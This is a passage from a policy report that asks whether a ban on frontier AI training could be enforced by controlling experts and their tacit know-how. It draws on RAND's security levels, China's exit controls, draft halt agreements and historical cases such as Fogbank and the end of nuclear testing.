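Developers already record most of what is needed to calculate U and K. If they disclosed both figures for each model, along with how many of its staff had trained a large model before, researchers could see how much the penalty depends on experience. The figures should separate experiments that any team would want to run from those that only repeat what an expert already knows. Published logs can provide part of this information. The *K2-Horizon* logs, for example, show how often the run went back to an earlier checkpoint, so anyone can work out how much compute those rollbacks wasted.

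A trial comparing teams with and without veterans could measure the full penalty for lacking veterans if the organisers set a fixed score for the models to reach and recorded how much compute and how many weeks each team used, and how many teams gave up. Having the teams train a second model would also show how quickly the penalty shrinks. A trial with models of a few billion parameters would be affordable but would miss problems that appear only on large clusters.

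Records of failed projects would also help. Companies rarely mention the models they abandon, so estimates based on published models make success look easier than it is. Researchers could confidentially survey engineers about how many large runs their employers had abandoned and whether someone with more experience would have saved them.

The most useful thing to know would be how fast methods would improve under a ban. In the first table, going from the lowest penalty to the highest slightly more than doubles the delay, while going from a sixfold yearly improvement to a 1.2-fold one increases it almost tenfold. Researchers could roughly estimate the rate by measuring how much of recent progress came from people with only a few chips, since a ban would be hardest to enforce against them. If their work alone would have halved the compute needed every two years, *g* would be about 1.4, and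 a developer with a penalty of 4.2 and a fixed amount of compute would wait about four years, instead of nearly eight at a *g* of 1.2.

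## Whether people and what they know can be controlled

Even if few people can train a frontier model, restricting them achieves little unless a government can stop them from joining a rogue developer or teaching its staff in other ways. No government has tried this to enforce a ban. But there is some evidence about which controls are practical, because AI companies already protect their methods from rivals and spies, and China restricts where some of its AI experts may travel.

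### Keeping methods inside a company

The RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is the most detailed account of how an AI company could protect what its staff know. The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. Participants rated how feasible each method of theft was for attackers of different strengths and how well each defence worked. The researchers then compared the ratings to find defences that were too weak or too strong. Most participants were security specialists and only one was an expert in AI research, so the study is a better guide to espionage than to how much the defences would slow research.

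The study lists 44 ways to steal an insight, 38 of them from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights. The other six matter mainly because people can reveal an idea by talking about it or leaving it on a screen. They include hiring or pressuring former employees and drawing information out of staff in friendly conversation. Participants worried most about spies who get information through people, and thought even the weakest attacker could exploit a former employee.

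Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then describe five levels of security, each of which adds to the one below.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main demands on staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Ordinary precautions, such as secure logins |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with those who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, formal limits on who knows what |
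| 4 | A state agency with 100 people, a year and $10 million | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of risky relationships, searches on leaving work |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | Government-style clearance, isolated buildings, no remote work, possibly living on site |

Defence contractors already work at something like level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would change daily life at an AI company much more. At level 4, the company would review what staff publish and post online, and allow remote work only from approved places. At level 5, staff could discuss the most sensitive methods only inside approved buildings, and some could not travel to certain countries. Only people cleared by a single government would have access, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers these companies employ. The buildings and clearances could take years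 to arrange. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that even such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

The participants disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity. A ban would change this tradeoff, because a coalition that has stopped frontier training doesn't need its experts to do it efficiently. But the measures rely on employers, who would have to monitor work laptops and search staff at the office door. If a ban led companies to close their training teams, many of the experts would no longer be employees and so would not be subject to either measure.

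### Why compartments damage teamwork

The main principle of the RAND framework is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access to only part of the knowledge. A company can keep a model's weights on a few well-guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so it tries to limit how much any one leak reveals.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose training data. She needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the data. In a company without controls, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who provides a summary. At level 3, someone on the other team writes a version without the secrets and sends it through a channel that records the transfer.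 At level 4, two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked.

At level 5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Administrators with no access to the technical content pass on her request. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at an agreed place.

At level 5, Chen receives so little information that a spy who recruited her would get very little. The summary will help her only if its writers know which details matter for her work, and with tacit knowledge they often don't. The circuit diagrams for the TEA laser did not give the length of a crucial wire, and other laboratories got it right by looking at a working machine. Strict compartments would rule out such visits. They would also make it harder to trace a fault that might come from the data, the code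 or the chips, because nobody could look at all three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes the strictest separation particularly difficult.

### Why skills are easier to contain than ideas

An idea escapes if one person reveals it, whereas a rogue developer that lacks know-how may need a whole group of experienced people. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 350 people have led a large training run, the top of the range estimated earlier, and that each has a 1 in 200 chance per year of helping a rogue developer. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps within a year is

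1 − 0.995^350 ≈ 83 percent.

So a developer that needs one idea known to all 350 will probably recruit someone who knows it within a year. If it needs a dozen of them, it will wait about seven years, because it can expect only 1.75 recruits a year. The annual rate of 1 in 200 is invented, and colleagues often leave together, which would shorten the wait. The wait also depends on who is qualified enough. About 3,800 people might be able to run one part of the work, and at the same rate they would supply 19 recruits a year, or a dozen in less than eight months.

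Skills and ideas therefore call for different controls. Marked documents and searches at the door can catch someone taking files but can't stop a person from leaving with ten years' experience. Because an idea can leak in a single conversation, a company trying to protect one has to worry even about conference dinners. A government trying to contain know-how could largely ignore short trips and watch for job changes and long stays abroad.

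### China's exit controls

China has the largest known programme for keeping AI experts at home. It began with informal pressure. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg article from May, reports that some engineers at private companies already had to tell the authorities about foreign travel. In 2025, officials told leading founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad.

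China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the leaders of state-owned companies, but such restrictions are unusual at private firms. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. A government applying personnel controls under a ban would have to choose people in roughly the same way. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry commented.

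China has also used exit bans in a dispute over Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta. According to ThePrint, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while investigating the deal, which the government later ordered Meta to undo.

A new regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Article 4 allows government departments to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Bans for the other offences in the article last six months to three years, but the text sets no time limit for bans on these grounds. Article 6 allows officials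 not to tell people about a ban if doing so could affect national security.

The regulation is separate from the approval system for AI staff. Two lawyers, 宋 and 管, explain in *841 号令深度解读* (2026) that it does not create a general requirement to get permission before leaving China. The approval system seems to rest on unpublished government instructions. But CISTEC, a Japanese export-control centre, concludes in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) that Article 4 of the regulation provides a clear legal basis for bans like the one reportedly imposed on Manus's chief executive. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would learn how China uses its new powers only once there were cases. China's internet regulator said that people with legitimate reasons to travel had nothing to worry about, according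 to AP's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026).

Later in September, Bloomberg reported that the approval system now covered some experts' families. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of that report, says that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. This may be meant to ensure that the executives come back. It is not yet clear whether the rule applies to the families of all restricted experts. The measures do not ban travel completely, but Bloomberg's sources expect them to cover more people.

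China has not published how many people are on the list, and nobody seems to have measured whether the controls keep know-how in the country. Their effect would be hard to isolate, because a growing share of Chinese graduates in the field was already staying before the approval system became public. Bloomberg suggests the controls could even backfire by prompting ambitious engineers to leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important.

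China aims to protect its technology and catch up with the United States, so it wants these experts to keep training models. Its controls are decent evidence that a state can stop named people at the border, but not that it could stop them from doing the work, as a ban would require. If China broke an agreement, the same controls would keep its experts available for a secret project and make it harder for any of them to leave and reveal it.

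### Export rules, lawsuits and money

Other countries mostly use milder measures. Under American export regulations, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States may need a licence, as if it had sent the technology to the employee's own country. The rule does not cover published information, and it would cover training know-how only if the government added that know-how to the control list.

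In October 2022 the United States began requiring American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. A similar rule for frontier AI training would restrict the work experts could do, wherever they lived, without limiting their travel.

Trade-secret law works best against people who take files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the 2025 indictment of a Chinese national who, according to prosecutors, uploaded confidential information from a large American technology company and then left to start his own. But courts generally let employees take their skill and experience, the tacit part of what they know, to a new job. Contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor do not solve the problem either, because California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, will not enforce most of them.

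Governments can also give experts reasons to stay. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that democracies should not copy China's coercion. It recommends better funding, a sense of public purpose and careful security rules for research.

Under a ban, governments might pay experts to do other work, as the United States, Europe and Japan did when they funded civilian research for former Soviet weapons scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. Paying 350 people $1 million each would cost $350 million a year, a small fraction of the $15 billion that Meta committed to its superintelligence group. Judging by Meta's signing bonuses, a rich state could offer any one person more. But that state would have to approach people who already had a comfortable income and might report the offer.

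### What proposals for a halt say about people

Published proposals for a halt to superintelligence mostly restrict what people may work on, not where they may go. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have an international body define which research is too dangerous and require members to forbid it. To check compliance, inspectors could interview people who used to do such research, track their locations and employers, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These measures are intrusive, but much less restrictive than banning researchers from leaving a country.

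Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. These provisions apply to AI systems and their development, and would not by themselves stop an engineer who lost their job from looking for similar work abroad. A national ban could therefore speed the spread of tacit knowledge at first, by putting many experienced people out of work at the same time.

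### The request to confine cryptography research

A current dispute in cryptography tests a similar idea on a small scale. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

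In her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. She favours careful disclosure, but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Earlier discoveries support her argument. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at a British intelligence agency secretly discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a key. American academics published the same idea in 1976. More recently, people at two companies broke the RSA factoring record within 16 days of each other.

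The request is too new to have had a measurable effect. It would also be a better test of controls on insights than of controls on know-how, because someone who finds a weakness in a code can usually explain it in writing to any competent specialist. Restricting people would not be enough if others could get the same result from an AI model, which is presumably why the companies are also restricting their models.

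### What governments can and cannot see

Personnel controls can only work on contacts that somebody notices.

| How know-how reaches a rogue developer | What other governments might notice | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Experts move abroad to join it | Border crossings, resignations, long absences | Most of what they know |
| Experts work for a front company at home | Employment and tax records, if someone checks who owns the company | Most of what they know |
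| Experts give advice over encrypted calls | Very little, except perhaps the payments | Ideas, and help with particular faults |
| Experts teach its staff at a university or on a course | The teaching, but not what the students do later | General skills |
| Its own staff learn from public logs and AI agents | Purchases and use of chips | Whatever other developers have documented |

Remote advice makes AI know-how harder to control than know-how about lasers or bombs. Visitors to a laser laboratory learned by standing next to the machine, but engineers follow a training run on a screen, so an adviser in another country can look at the same graphs and error messages as the people in the room. This weakens the assumption that know-how passes only to people who spend months working side by side. But a long series of calls is riskier for the project seeking advice than a single call, because each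 one adds to the chance that someone will notice or that the adviser will have second thoughts. The project also has to reveal its existence to the adviser.

Teaching is easier to detect but harder to forbid, because most of what a student learns about training small models or running large clusters has ordinary uses, and a government can't tell in advance which student will later join a secret project. Successful nuclear programmes relied heavily on similar training abroad.

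All these controls lose much of their value if one capable country refuses to take part. By the same rough count as before, China's six leading developers employ between 24 and 150 people who have led a large training run. If China stayed outside an agreement, American controls would not affect these people, and China's own exit rules would help keep them in the country. An agreement that included both countries would cover most of the experts, but not those at Mistral in France or at the university in Abu Dhabi that trained *K2-Horizon*. That university has already completed a run about twice as large as the draft agreement would allow. A government with a team like that could repeat the run without recruiting anyone, so controls elsewhere could only stop it from hiring better people.

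Keeping track of experts could help a coalition find a secret project, even if it could not deprive the project of staff. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Inspectors who knew where several hundred AI experts worked and could speak to them regularly would probably notice if a dozen from the same team stopped turning up. Scher and colleagues' interviews and employment checks are better suited to this than exit bans, and would leave experts free to travel. But they would work only in countries that let the inspectors in.

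## Whether the know-how would fade under a long ban

The know-how for frontier training would be lost only after a long halt in the work itself. Keeping experts where inspectors can find them would not be enough. No ban has yet stopped frontier training, so the evidence has to come from other technologies that people stopped making or using.

### A material the United States had to relearn

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The US weapons complex made it in the 1980s, then closed the plant and dismantled everything except a small pilot facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish a submarine-launched warhead called the W76. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for the US Congress, the agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank because it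 had kept few records and almost all the staff with production experience had retired or left.

NNSA recognised the risk and planned to spend two years relearning the process in a new plant. But the plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. It completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule. GAO put the cost of the Fogbank problems at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute material, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready while it waited.

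Lost skill was only part of the problem. GAO mostly blamed poor management, and noted that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. NNSA had also let funding for experiments at the pilot facility lapse. In its reply, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied losing the recipe. It admitted that retirements had complicated the work, but said the new material was at least as good as the old.

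The dates suggest that relearning how to make Fogbank took NNSA about as long as it had expected. The new plant opened around March 2006, and the agency said it had been making the material successfully since the spring of 2008. So after a gap of nearly twenty years, it needed about two years in the plant, on top of the earlier pilot work. It also had advantages that a rogue developer might lack, such as old warheads to examine and design laboratories that had never closed.

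Los Alamos published its own account of the cause in 2009. The original process had left an impurity in the material, and nobody had realised that a later step depended on it. Modern methods removed more of the impurity, which made the product worse. Once the engineers understood this, they deliberately added the right amount.

The original workers didn't know this fact and so could not have passed it on, which means that keeping a few of them employed might have helped less than one would expect. AI training could have similar hidden dependencies. For example, a recipe might work only because of a default setting in some software, and fail when a later version changes it. But a developer can keep an exact copy of the old software, which NNSA could not do with its old plant.

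### Skills that faded despite efforts to keep them

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 but tried to preserve its ability to test. According to Ritchie, President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to remain able to carry out a test within two to three years of a decision to do so. Staff at the Nevada test site ran exercises and kept a list of retirees they could call back.

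Even so, a Johns Hopkins study concluded in 2021 that the country would struggle to meet that deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment was no longer in use. A retired Los Alamos associate director said that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". A test needs people from about 15 specialties to work together, so keeping a few people in practice is not enough.

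How much the loss matters depends on what the government wants to do. In 2017 the department said it could carry out a simple test in six to ten months if it could waive some of the usual procedures, but that a test to develop a new capability would take five years. In a 2010 report quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute wrote that, according to some experts, staff who had never built or tested the existing warhead designs might barely be able to rebuild them quickly and reliably. Rebuilding them that way is much harder than making a crude bomb.

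A field can also start losing people before its work ends. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013), a student paper at the US Air War College, reports that this happened during Germany's phase-out of nuclear power. The number of nuclear science students fell dramatically while plants were still running, and the authorities had trouble finding experts to keep those plants safe. A ban on frontier training would probably deter newcomers in the same way. But a coalition enforcing the ban would need inspectors who could recognise a forbidden training run, so it would have to preserve some of the know-how itself.

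### Skills that became equipment

PCR, the method of copying DNA, and the cyclotron followed the opposite pattern, because manufacturers built much of the skill into equipment. Dennis notes that a company can now buy a synchrotron, a particle accelerator more sophisticated than the cyclotron, for industrial work. Losing the people who first mastered these techniques would now do little harm.

However, building a skill into equipment protects it only while people have a reason to maintain the equipment. Some of the know-how has just moved to the companies that make the machines, and they keep it because they have customers. If nobody bought a PCR machine for thirty years, the existing ones would break down and somebody would have to relearn how to make them.

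Large-scale training has already moved some way towards the PCR pattern, since software handled about 99 percent of the failures during Llama 3's training. It is also far better documented than Fogbank was. Code, training logs and model weights can be copied exactly, and people all over the world have copies of the public ones.

But software can stop working when the hardware or other software it depends on changes, as Solar Open's developers found with their new chips. Training code from 2026 might not run on any chip on sale in 2036.

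Software obsolescence matters less than it seems. If a ban closed the chip factories, it would also stop many of the changes that make software obsolete, and a rogue developer could run old software on old chips until the chips wore out. If the factories stayed open to make chips for permitted uses, manufacturers would keep much of the software up to date for their customers. The developer would still have to adapt the rest, but AI agents can already do some of that work.

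Failures during Llama 3's training also give a rough idea of how long old chips might last. Meta's cluster of about 16,000 chips had about 18 failures a year for every 100 chips. Many of these failures had other causes, but even if every one had destroyed a chip, more than 2,000 chips would still work after ten years of constant use, which is plenty for a training run of 10^24 operations. After thirty years, fewer than 100 would. Ageing chips may fail more often, but chips in storage should last longer. A thirty-year ban that stopped anyone from making new chips might therefore reduce the stock of working chips more than it reduced the skill.

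### What people could still practise

Most of the craft has close relatives that a ban would probably permit.

| Part of the craft | Permitted work that would exercise it | What people would stop learning |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping thousands of chips running | Scientific computing, running existing models | Very little |
| Splitting a model across chips | Running large models, training smaller ones | How to do it for the largest training runs |
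| Choosing and cleaning data | Training smaller models | Which mixtures suit a large model |
| Recovering from loss spikes | Training smaller models | How to handle spikes that appear only at large scale |
| Designing reinforcement learning | Training narrow systems, such as robot controllers | How to set and score tasks for a general model |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would still allow a lot of practice. Training Meta's OPT-175B took well under the agreement's limit of 10^24 operations. SmolLM3's training had used only about 2 × 10^22 operations when its engineers noticed the seeding bug. People could therefore run into most of the problems in the public logs without breaking the agreement.

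Small models can also mislead engineers about large ones, as the *K2-Horizon* team found when it compared data mixtures. Engineers who had trained only small models might not suspect this. Under a long ban, the know-how would probably change rather than vanish, as Sims argues happened to weapons knowledge after testing stopped. Engineers would get better at making small models efficient and worse at judging large ones.

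A coalition could make the skill fade faster by setting a much lower limit, but it would give up many useful and fairly harmless models. It might also want to preserve the skill so that it could resume development once researchers had found a safe way to do it.

### Ten years and thirty years

An engineer who is 30 when a ban begins will be 40 after ten years and 60 after thirty, so retirement would remove few of the younger experts in the first decade. Many would be out of practice, and some might be overconfident, as American weapons designers were after only three years without tests. But they could still recognise a familiar fault and teach younger colleagues. Experts can also scatter before they retire. In the Fogbank case, NNSA lost most of its experienced staff within little more than a decade.

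After thirty years, few people who had led a frontier training run would still be working. Cottier's model gives a rough estimate of how much longer a project would take without any of them. With 1,000 H100 chips, a project that would take experts 46 days would take a team learning from scratch about 13 months, plus whatever time the team spent learning before the project started.

That delay is useful, but it is much shorter than the time needed to start from scratch. Developers would probably have to do that only if the code, logs and working chips were lost along with the experts. The estimate is more doubtful for models that public records don't cover, because the methods for training them might be lost if companies closed and deleted their files.

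### What would have to go besides jobs

The four elements that Ritchie identifies in a nuclear weapons programme (materials, competencies, meanings and institutions) can help identify what else a country would have to dismantle. In what scholars call weak decline, a government breaks the links between the elements but leaves each one intact, so somebody can reconnect them later. In strong decline, the elements themselves have decayed so far that people can hardly rebuild the system.

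In the 1990s, the American nuclear weapons programme began to decline. The end of the Cold War made the weapons seem less important, senior officials lost interest in them, careers in the field became less attractive, and production plants closed. Officials estimated that moving the work of one closed plant elsewhere would take at least 12 years. The government halted the decline by investing heavily in laboratories and simulation, because it still wanted the weapons. A country that wanted to return to frontier training might do the same.

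For AI, the materials include chips, chip factories, data centres, training data and stored weights. The competencies belong to former frontier staff and to everyone who can run a large cluster or train a small model. The institutions include the companies and investors behind frontier models, and the university courses and conferences that turn beginners into experts. Closing the frontier companies' training teams would leave most of this in place.

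The meanings people attach to a technology may be the hardest part to change. Ritchie thinks disarmament would be most secure if people came to see nuclear weapons as shameful, as they now see slavery and chemical warfare. He also quotes MacKenzie's picture of a world that has uninvented the car. It has no car factories, petrol or roads, nobody alive has ever driven, and people are satisfied with some other form of transport. A ban that stopped frontier training but left existing models in use would be more like closing the car factories while everyone kept driving. More than a billion people would still use AI and know what it was good for, and many would want better models.

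### The conditions for uninvention

Most of the conditions drawn from the nuclear case would not hold for AI training under a ban like the one in the draft agreement.

- *Documents are not enough.* This is partly true. A capable team with enough chips could probably repeat a run like those in the public logs, but companies have not published many of their newest methods.
- *The missing skills take years to learn.* This is probably false for matching older models. Databricks and Meta learned enough in months, though both had capable engineers to begin with. It may be true for the largest runs, where nobody outside a few companies has tried.
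- *Few people have the skills, and neighbouring work does not teach them.* This is false. Well over a few hundred people can probably run one part of a large project, and training smaller models teaches much of the rest.
- *The skills stay in people.* This is becoming less true as developers build their experience into software and AI models learn from written records of the work.
- *Practice stops everywhere, for a generation or two.* This would be false under the draft agreement, which permits fairly large runs. Meeting this condition would take a much lower limit and the cooperation of nearly every capable country.
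- *Nothing cruder would do.* This depends on the rogue developer's aim. One that is content with the abilities of a 2026 open-weight model can download it and needs no training skill at all. One that wants superintelligence has no cruder substitute.
- *Rebuilding takes long enough for other states to notice and respond.* This could be true, but mainly because of limits on chips. With 10,000 chips, even a team learning from scratch would need only about six weeks of computing for a run of 10^24 operations. With 100, it would need more than ten years.
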